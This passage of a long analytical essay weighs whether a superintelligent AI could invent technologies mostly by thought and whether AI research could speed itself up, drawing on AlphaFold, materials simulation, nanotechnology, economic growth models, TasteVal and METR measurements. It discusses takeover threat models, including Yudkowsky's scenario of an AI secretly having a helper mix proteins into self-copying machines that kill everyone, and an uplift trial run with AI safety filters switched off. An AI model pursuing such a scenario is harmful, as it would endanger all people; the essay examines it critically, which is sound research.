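Like the Navier–Stokes solution that Alexander cites, these results are weaker evidence about technology, because a computer can check a proof without observations of the world. A proved theorem also stays proved, as djbinder points out, while a drug that works in one group of patients can fail in the next. Even in mathematics, where reasoning alone works best, the model solved fewer than one in ten of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, though more computing would presumably have solved more.

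In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. One result is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the saving is so tiny that he does not expect anyone to use it. He thinks dismissing the work for its lack of direct practical implications would be foolish, because mathematical ideas tend to become useful once people, or AI models, understand them. He is probably right, though finding those uses will often require trials, which the proofs did not.

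### New predictions from old measurements

Some problems fall between pure mathematics and the Wrights' workshop because people have already taken the measurements but nobody has yet understood everything in them. Such cases are more common in biology than its reputation as an experimental science suggests. Aghayeva (2026) argues in *On the Role of Theory in Biology* that theory has often helped biologists make discoveries as well as summarise them. James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA in 1953 by building models, but they depended on X-ray measurements by Rosalind Franklin and others.

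AlphaFold 2 did something similar on a much larger scale. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Physicists have known the relevant laws for about a century, but calculating the fold from them is too slow for most proteins. Google DeepMind instead trained AlphaFold on around 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out and shared in a public archive since 1971. AlphaFold also used the genetic sequences of related proteins, which record changes that have already occurred during evolution.

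AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of over 200 million proteins, more than 1,000 for each one it learned from. This is the best evidence from biology for Yudkowsky's claim that existing data contains far more than people have extracted. It is also good evidence for Robbins, because AlphaFold depended on laboratory work. The measured shapes it learned from took half a century to collect and cost about $17 billion, at a commonly quoted $100,000 each. Showing that its predictions were right also required new measurements, which the organisers of a scientific contest kept secret and then compared with AlphaFold's answers.

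Weather forecasting has an even longer archive. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on decades of past weather and records of thousands of tropical cyclones. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), the model can give people an extra day of warning. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that by early September the model had predicted the paths of the year's storms better than every other public model and the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center.

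The model needed no new experiments, because satellites, ships and aircraft had already been measuring storms for other reasons. Each new storm also tests the model's forecasts. But the model still needs new measurements every day, because each forecast has to start from the current state of the atmosphere.

The quality of the old data also matters. Most AI weather models learn from "analysis" data, an estimate of past weather that forecasters produce by combining measurements with a physical model. *WeatherNext 3*, which describes DeepMind's newer system, notes that a model trained only on such estimates inherits their errors. A cleverer learner could perhaps detect some errors that make the data inconsistent, but not errors that are consistent throughout it. To address this, DeepMind added direct observations from satellites and weather stations.

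Even with good data, somebody has to decide how to analyse it. In *No. 033*, Torres (2026) describes a test in which 30 AI agents tried to replicate one study of gene activity in bacteria and ended up with 18 incompatible methods of analysis. Human scientists disagree in much the same way, and better agents might agree more. But agreement would not prove them right, and sometimes the quickest way to choose between two analyses is to repeat the experiment.

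### Novices in a laboratory

AlphaFold and the hurricane model make predictions. Making something is different, because a person may have the right instructions and still be unable to follow them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models of the time, with the companies' safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

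Over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, the novices attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic code. They had to measure tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. They received no instruction, only the goal and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant. They could try as often as they liked.

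The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which involved cells, DNA and the virus. Four did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or supplies. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

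AI still seemed to help somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

These results fit Robbins' view that knowing is not the same as doing, but they only weakly support it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. It tested mid-2025 models, which are now very old. It also tested beginners, who could not always tell when the AI was wrong, and an expert or a robot might have made better use of the same advice. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive from the internet alone.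 Hong and colleagues had expected that task to depend on tacit knowledge passed from teacher to student, so biology may depend less on such knowledge than people assume.

Newer models have not completely removed the difficulty. Torres reports a test from October 2026, built from real laboratory records, in which leading models got the individual steps of DNA assembly right but failed to combine them into working procedures. Better planning might fix that, as it has in programming. Both studies used well-known procedures, so neither tested discovery. An AI trying to create a new kind of virus would have to solve these practical problems and also find out whether its design worked.

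### Why simulation does not replace experiment

A superintelligence might try to replace laboratory experiments with simulations. Kelly objected that a complete simulation of a living body would run more slowly than the body, but even much simpler things are hard to simulate. titotal, who simulates materials for a living, explains why in *AI is not taking over material science (for now)*. Schrödinger's equation in principle describes the electrons in any material, and nearly all the material's ordinary properties follow from it, but nobody can solve it exactly for anything much more complicated than a hydrogen atom.

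The reason is that every electron affects every other. If we divide the space around one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, into ten steps in each direction, we get 1,000 points. Each of the atoms' 28 electrons could be at any of these points, so the computer has to keep track of 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, combinations. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no ordinary computer could store that many combinations, however clever its programmer.

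Physicists use approximations instead. The most common, density functional theory, calculates the density of electrons at each point instead of tracking each electron, which makes it possible to simulate hundreds of atoms. The answers are often good, but the errors are hard to predict. titotal says that even the best methods can be wrong by 10% or more about a material's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current. An error of that size can be the difference between blue and green light in an LED. More accurate methods also slow down sharply as the number of electrons grows. If the time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, ten times as many electrons take 10,000 times as long.

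AI has helped here, but less than its makers announced. In 2021 DeepMind published an improved, machine-learned approximation. When other researchers tried it on a wider range of materials, it failed to produce a result for about 30% of them. Researchers using an automated laboratory later reported making 43 new materials, but another team concluded that none was new. A less famous method has done better. Researchers run many slow quantum simulations, train a model on them to predict the forces between atoms, and then use the model for much larger simulations. Work that once took a supercomputer can now run on a laptop, though the model inherits any errors in the simulations it learned from.

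titotal wrote before the mathematics results of 2026, and they weaken the pessimistic side of this argument. Finding a better approximation is partly a mathematical problem, and mathematics is where AI has improved most. Nobody has proved that today's approximations are close to the best possible. But a superintelligence with a new method would still have to know when to trust it. For a material unlike any that people have measured, it could compare the method with slower simulations, if those were feasible, or with the material itself.

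An inaccurate simulation can still be useful. Suppose a chemist has a million candidate materials but can make only 100. A quick, rough simulation might discard 99% of them, and a slower one 99% of the rest, leaving 100. The simulations only have to avoid discarding the good ones. titotal thinks AI could be very useful in the early stages of such a search. This kind of screening can greatly reduce the number of trials, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, but someone still has to make the last 100 materials, and knowing a crystal's structure isn't enough to know how to make it.

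Some researchers already seem to have more ideas than they can test. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, but nearly half had a growing backlog of untested ideas. The backlog shows that testing has become the slower step for those researchers, but not that they have chosen the right ideas to test. An AI that chose better might shorten the queue.

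### "Diamondoid bacteria"

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a weapon invented by thought is a swarm of machines he calls diamondoid bacteria. The scenario begins much as *That Alien Message* ends, with an unwitting helper mixing proteins the AI has designed. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds self-copying machines out of a diamond-like material. The machines live on sunlight and air, spread on the wind and kill everyone at the same moment. He presents this scenario as the least a superintelligence could do and expects a real one to think of something better.

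The idea of such factories is older than Yudkowsky's scenario. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk, that would turn natural gas into diamond-like products with every atom in its intended place. titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) examines what happened when people tried to build one.

The first step was to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. This is hard because a tool of that size cannot grip and let go. It has to form a chemical bond with the atoms and then break it. titotal compares this to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and tearing your hand away. In one simulation, the atoms came away with the tool four times out of five. In a later, more elaborate simulation, the same tool left them on the surface every time. Both simulations were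 approximations, and only an experiment could settle which was right.

That trial never took place. Only one experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. The atoms on a diamond surface are extremely difficult to image, so the researchers could not have seen whether the tool had worked. Nobody had foreseen this problem in a decade of theoretical work. The original plan had promised nanofactories on the market by 2030, but the group moved to silicon, where it flipped a tiny mechanical switch.

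titotal guesses that the technology is at least 60 years away at the present rate of research, if it is possible at all. Chemistry gives further grounds for doubt. *grey goo is unlikely*, an essay on self-copying nanomachines, includes the objection that to make atoms react in exactly the right way "you need something very much like an enzyme". A simple mechanical arm would not be enough.

Yudkowsky's defenders answer that the project was small and short of money, so its failure is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. They add that sixty years of work would take six at ten times the speed. They also argue that an AI could engineer living things instead of starting with diamond, since enzymes exist and bacteria already copy themselves without any new physics. Finally, they point out that a beginner at chess can be sure a grandmaster will win without knowing which moves the grandmaster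 will play.

The last point is fair, but someone who keeps giving the same example of how an AI could win should become somewhat less confident when the example turns out not to work. Anyone who makes the reply about speed accepts that the machines would need years of laboratory work, and so gives up the claim that an AI could invent them in days, mostly by thought. Engineered bacteria are more plausible than diamond ones, and therefore more worrying. But they would still have to survive outdoors, spread and kill, and an AI could not be certain that they would do any of these without testing them.

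Yudkowsky has cited AlphaFold against people who doubted that an AI could design the first proteins. But AlphaFold was trained on 170,000 measured protein structures, and nobody has measured a working part of a diamond nanomachine.

### Problems that thought can solve

Yudkowsky is closest to right about problems where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. He is also right about many problems where the new case resembles many that people have already measured, such as predicting the next hurricane or the shape of an ordinary protein. In both kinds of problem, a more intelligent system can make a lot of progress without new experiments, and recent AI has made more than most sceptics expected.

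Robbins is right about inventions that have to work in conditions nobody has measured. Before 1901, everything the Wrights had read was consistent with several wing designs that would have flown very differently. A designer in that position can think of a better test or a more cautious design, but can't work out which design is best by thinking harder. The plague in *AI 2027* is an extreme example, because there is no record of a disease spreading the way it does in the story.

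What can be discovered without new experiments changes over time, though. In 1971 only a laboratory could discover the shape of a typical protein, but by 2020 a computer could predict it, because thousands of scientists had spent the years between adding structures to an archive for other purposes. Each experiment that people publish or automated laboratories carry out may be one that a future AI will not need to run. Robbins' objection could therefore become weaker every year, even if no AI ever learns to do without data.

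## Whether AI research can speed itself up

AI research needs experiments as much as any other field, but its experiments are unusually quick. To try a new way of training a model, researchers change some code, run it on their chips and read off a score, often within hours. AI already does some of this work. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests code, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

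A rapid takeoff depends on AI research more than on any other field, because Good's intelligence explosion requires machines to speed up only the research that produces better machines. They could turn to medicine or weapons afterwards. Robbins' objection still applies, but here the AI would be waiting for experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its models. AI researchers evidently rely on trial and error as heavily as Robbins would expect.

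### The growth condition

If an AI could do everything a company's human researchers do, and the company bought no more chips, further progress would have to come from software. One measure of that progress is software efficiency, the amount of useful work a company gets from the same computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that matching GPT-2, a 2019 model, took about 700 times less computing power by 2026. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which then look for the next improvement.

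The next improvement will usually be harder to find, so the outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Let *d* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles once. Software alone can produce an explosion only if

*d* > 1,

which means that each doubling of research input must more than double software efficiency. In the growth model that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, *d* equals *λ*/(1 − *φ*), so duplicated work and harder ideas both reduce it. It has much the same role as *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a reactor.

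Small differences in *d* greatly change how quickly software improves. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month and researchers never duplicate work. Ten doublings, a gain of about 1,000 times, then take a little over three months if *d* is 2, about six months if it is 1.2 and ten months if it is exactly 1. If *d* is 0.7, each doubling takes about a third longer than the last, and all ten take four and a half years.

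In 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, published some of the most detailed estimates of *d*. He and Daniel Eth compared how fast software had improved in several fields with how fast research effort had grown, and concluded that the feedback could well be strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty. In a later report, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for *d*, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought there was about a 60% chance that automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

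The range extends well above and below 1, so the historical data don't settle whether an explosion would happen. Computing power for experiments also grew quickly in the years Davidson and his colleagues studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips. An AI limited to a fixed number of chips would not have that help.

### Ideas that get harder to find

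Economists have measured how quickly research gets harder in other fields. In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at about the same rate only because the industry put 18 times as much effort into research.

The philosopher David Thorstad uses this finding in "Against the singularity hypothesis", a paper that Riley Harris summarises on the Effective Altruism Forum. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than the cleverest people within months or a few years. He considers this an extraordinary claim for which nobody has offered extraordinary evidence. Besides the growing difficulty of research, he cites physical and financial limits and the chance that one slow component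 will hold back the rest. He also doubts that better hardware brings proportionally better results. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, but exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction.

By Bloom and his colleagues' figures, research effort on chips doubled about four times over those 43 years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes *d* about 5, far above the threshold. For the American economy as a whole, their estimates imply a *d* of only about a third. So ideas can get much harder to find without preventing an explosion, and the outcome depends on whether AI software resembles computer chips or the rest of the economy.

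Thorstad's doubt about hardware is a better objection, because adding transistors did not make chips proportionally better at anything a designer does. However, the growth condition requires more AI researchers rather than cleverer ones, and doubling efficiency does double the number of copies. Whether a million copies achieve much more than a thousand depends on how often they duplicate each other's work.

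Thorstad also answers the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers' example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat cleverer than most people and designed vastly better machines. Thorstad replies that this shows at most that the claim is true at one level of intelligence, whereas an intelligence explosion requires it to stay true as intelligence keeps rising. Thorstad is right, and the same objection applies to *d*, which could start above 1 and fall below it as researchers use up the easier improvements.

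One commenter on Harris' summary objected that standard growth models predict accelerating growth even with steep diminishing returns, provided that machines can replace workers and growth pays for more machines. Another replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive and had only asked for positive evidence to outweigh them. Little such evidence existed when he wrote, but researchers have since collected some.

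### Sharing the chips

A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. How much this slows them depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists describe with the formula

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here Y is research output, K is experimental compute, L is cognitive labour and *a* is the weight given to compute. The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. A negative ρ means the inputs are complements, like cars and drivers, so a shortage of either limits output. If ρ is positive, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other.

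Suppose *a* is 0.5, K stays at 1 and L grows without limit. If ρ is −1, L^ρ is 1/L, which approaches zero, so Y approaches 0.5^(−1) = 2. If ρ is −0.2, L^ρ also approaches zero, but Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32.

| ρ | Output with 10 times the thinking | With 1,000 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

The first row is Amdahl's law again, for a project that is half thinking. The speedup in the second row also has a ceiling, so it is not an explosion in the mathematical sense. But research that went 32 times faster would fit a decade of progress into less than four months, at least until ideas became harder to find. To rule out a rapid takeoff, one therefore has to show that compute limits the speedup to a small factor, not just that it is a bottleneck.

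Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily computing power can replace researchers by looking at what companies buy. If computing power becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing power per employee. They used figures from 2014 to 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Computing power and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

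Their first calculation gives a σ of 2.58, so thinking can easily replace compute and an explosion is possible if *d* is above 1. Their second gives −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments. They show that if σ is below 1, software could explode only if ideas were getting easier to find, in which case human researchers could have set off the explosion by themselves. They find that implausible.

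The two calculations disagree because they define an experiment differently. The first counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper over the decade. Companies responded by buying far more of it per employee, which looks like substituting computing power for labor. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest model. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them, seemingly because they had no alternative. Which definition is right depends on whether researchers can trust small, cheap tests or have to repeat them at nearly full size.

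The data are too poor to settle whether AI research can speed itself up. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, and they guessed some of the wages from job advertisements. They also assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year that implies research used nine times as much as final training. The two sources may define research differently, but their ratios differ by a factor of 27.

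Past purchases also can't show how much a superhuman researcher could learn from small tests. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a company that can predict full-size results from tests a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat this predictive ability as fixed. An AI that was much better at such predictions would ease the bottleneck, and Yudkowsky and Soares in effect predict this for science in general.

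### TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, directly measured part of this ability, which they call experimental taste, or skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. They keep the test's eight AI research problems secret, but they published a similar one, in which the researcher must choose the best training text for a small model from a huge pool of unfiltered web pages in nine languages.

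Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work to separate taste from programming. The model being tested only describes each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the result, and the first model decides what to try next. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts used the same coding model and had the same budget, and the best human attempt at each problem was the standard for comparison.

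A model that reaches the human score in half the chip time gets a "compute multiplier" of 2, because its taste has the same effect as doubling its chip time. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, scored 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), and an average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best score doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then.

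This is about the closest anyone has come to measuring how much the need for experiments falls as thinking improves. A factor of 2.3 is much smaller than the factors of 10 or 100 that would make Yudkowsky's predictions plausible. But if the recent trend continued, the best models would reach a factor of 10 about six months after Opus 5.5, and a factor of 100 within another year.

There are good reasons to doubt that it will continue so neatly. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of how quickly they reach them, has doubled only every 14.6 months and has not accelerated. The models have mostly become faster at reaching results that people can also reach. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' submissions. But the human experts invented nothing either, so the problems may not have required invention.

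The problems also give quick, clear feedback, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to measure the drop reliably. The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The best human experts first measured how much a result varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

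Two further tests bear on whether thinking can replace experiments altogether. In one, models had to predict the results of 1,173 experiments without running them. The best model closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. At the present rate, models would not close 90% of the gap until late 2030. In the other test, a version of Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It appeared to use its chip time about 1.4 times as efficiently, but the uncertainty range includes no gain.

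TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and about 77% for another researcher. If models improve more slowly at choosing problems than at designing experiments, people could remain the bottleneck for some time after machines surpass them at experimental work.

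### Signs of acceleration in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tracked a broader ability. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. They also tried tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

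A long time horizon doesn't show that research is going faster, since a company might still be waiting for chips. METR therefore looked inside one company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

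If that is correct, the top row of the substitution table already looks too pessimistic, since in that row even unlimited extra thinking would not quite double the pace. But Anthropic may also have had more computing power for its experiments, and outsiders can't check the calculation. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

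On 22 November, OpenAI published its own record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). This loss, measured before the later training that turns a model into an assistant, shows how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

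This might be the start of a software explosion, but it also has a more ordinary explanation. The blogger gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model behind the sudden improvement as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the improvement came from combining ordinary human research with a backlog of unused chips, and the curve should flatten again once OpenAI has used up both. Loss figures for models trained in 2027 should help to show which explanation is right.

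Broader measures of ability also don't show a matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a model could get much better at predicting text without improving as much on tests that allow it to reason at length.

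Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan says that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, only about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4.

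Chips could limit an explosion in a second way. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements in software gave their full benefit only in larger training runs, so a company with a fixed number of chips might run out of useful improvements. Kaplan's figures suggest this limit matters less, because Anthropic has advanced a long way without enormous runs. But he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that uses fewer chips for its final training run may still need a great many to discover how to do so, much as Robbins' argument would predict.

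The AI Futures Project gave a lot of weight to evidence that AI is speeding up AI research when it moved its date for automated AI researchers to 2027. Before that, even the author with the earliest date gave them only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecast should not count as independent confirmation of that speedup.

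The forecasts are also very sensitive to research taste, which nobody had measured directly until October. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend for taste into the group's model, using settings from August, the chance that improving taste alone would make AI research accelerate without end rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill on eight small problems grows at the same rate as skill at a leading laboratory.

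### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI research is already past the threshold. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and asked how much each extra point speeds up research. They calculated that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point made research at least 15% more productive.

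Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since said that AI makes them about four times as productive, and a 9% gain for each of the 16 points compounds to roughly that much. The researchers think the staff exaggerate, so the true figure is probably lower, but they also think it is rising.

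The threshold is uncertain. They get 15% by assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They also list an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Because the answer depends on this disputed input, the calculation can't offer much reassurance or justify much alarm.

It also leaves out improvements in taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn added them, the feedback became strong enough under most of the assumptions they tried, but only in a laboratory where AI does all the research. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the result depended on the other assumptions, and the feedback was never strong enough once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this human share separately. AI can improve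 by doing more work per chip or by taking over tasks that only people could do before. The second kind matters because the remaining human tasks would otherwise hold back everything else.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction novelist, is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model but concludes that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources. He still expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

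The best evidence for his argument came two months later, when Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on AI's work inside those companies. He looked at the length of the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario's figure was over 100 times as long as either company's.

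A constant gap between test scores and practical ability would only postpone the explosion. If ability doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work reached the level of today's test scores in about a year and a half. But Naam reports that the gap widened between June and October, which suggests that practical ability is growing more slowly than the test scores. This is a serious problem for forecasts that treat the two as interchangeable, but less so for METR's assessment of Anthropic, which concerned the speed of progress rather than the length of tasks. That assessment appeared after Naam wrote in September that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

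### "The Goodhart Singularity"

Reed argues that even an explosion in AI research might produce a machine that is brilliant at AI research but mediocre at most other things, because AI gets good at what it can practise, and a data centre offers practice at very little besides programming and mathematics. This is close to Robbins' objection, but it concerns the AI's skills instead of its inventions.

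Programming is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, whereas for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He argues that a more efficient learner would not solve the problem, because for many tasks the relevant data do not exist. Programmers share their code on GitHub, but he points out that no similar archive exists for knife fights or for talks with the Houthis.

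He doesn't think simulation would help much either. An AI that trained its successor to run for president could check only whether the successor did well in a simulated election. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Some information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until somebody offers them a product. Reed therefore expects general superintelligence to arrive only after companies are using AI throughout the economy.

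Several of the 2026 measurements fit this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The models METR tested did worst where success was a matter of judgement. Cunningham and colleagues' equations also allow "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms to accelerate without the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs.

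Reed asks for evidence that training on checkable problems produces general skill. Alexander, arguing against Pinker, points out that models that improve at one task have often improved at others they did not specifically practise, such as political forecasting. Kinniment and colleagues also find that models are getting better at tasks that are hard to score, though they started from a low level. These results provide some of the evidence Reed wants, but not enough to show that a model could go from designing algorithms to running a company without practice.

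A commenter on his essay makes the more practical objection that companies can start with the industries where AI is easiest to introduce, collect data there and use what they learn to move on to harder ones. Reed himself mentions that an AI company could build its own factories and record the workers. Both routes take time and money, but a company that expected them to lead to superintelligence would have plenty of reason to spend both.

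AI researchers working at great speed might also find a way for machines to learn unfamiliar jobs as people do, by picking them up as they go, and from very few examples. Cunningham and colleagues mention this as a way for narrow progress to turn quickly into broad progress. Reed doubts that machines in a data centre could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide variety of real problems to test it on. He may be underestimating how many they already have, since people bring AI models new problems from nearly every occupation each day. But a machine would still need a few examples of each new job, and for negotiating a ceasefire or running a factory, it could get them only as fast as the people and equipment involved could work.

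## How far experiments and institutions can be sped up

Much laboratory equipment could work faster, because it often sits idle while people mix samples, carry them between machines, read the results and decide what to try the next day. In an automated laboratory, robots do the mixing and carrying. If an AI also makes the decisions, the whole cycle can run with little human help.

### A laboratory directed by GPT-5

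In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a loop of this kind that OpenAI built with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to make protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, in which technicians break open bacteria, keep the parts that build proteins, and add DNA and a mixture of salts, sugars and other ingredients. Small changes to the recipe can have large, hard-to-predict effects on the yield.

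GPT-5 wrote recipes to be tested on plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes, four times each. A program rejected any design the robots could not carry out. At Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston, robotic arms moved the plates between machines that filled the wells, kept them warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly they glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contained more of it. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes on possible explanations and designed the next plates.

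After six rounds, six months and nearly 30,000 recipes, the best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

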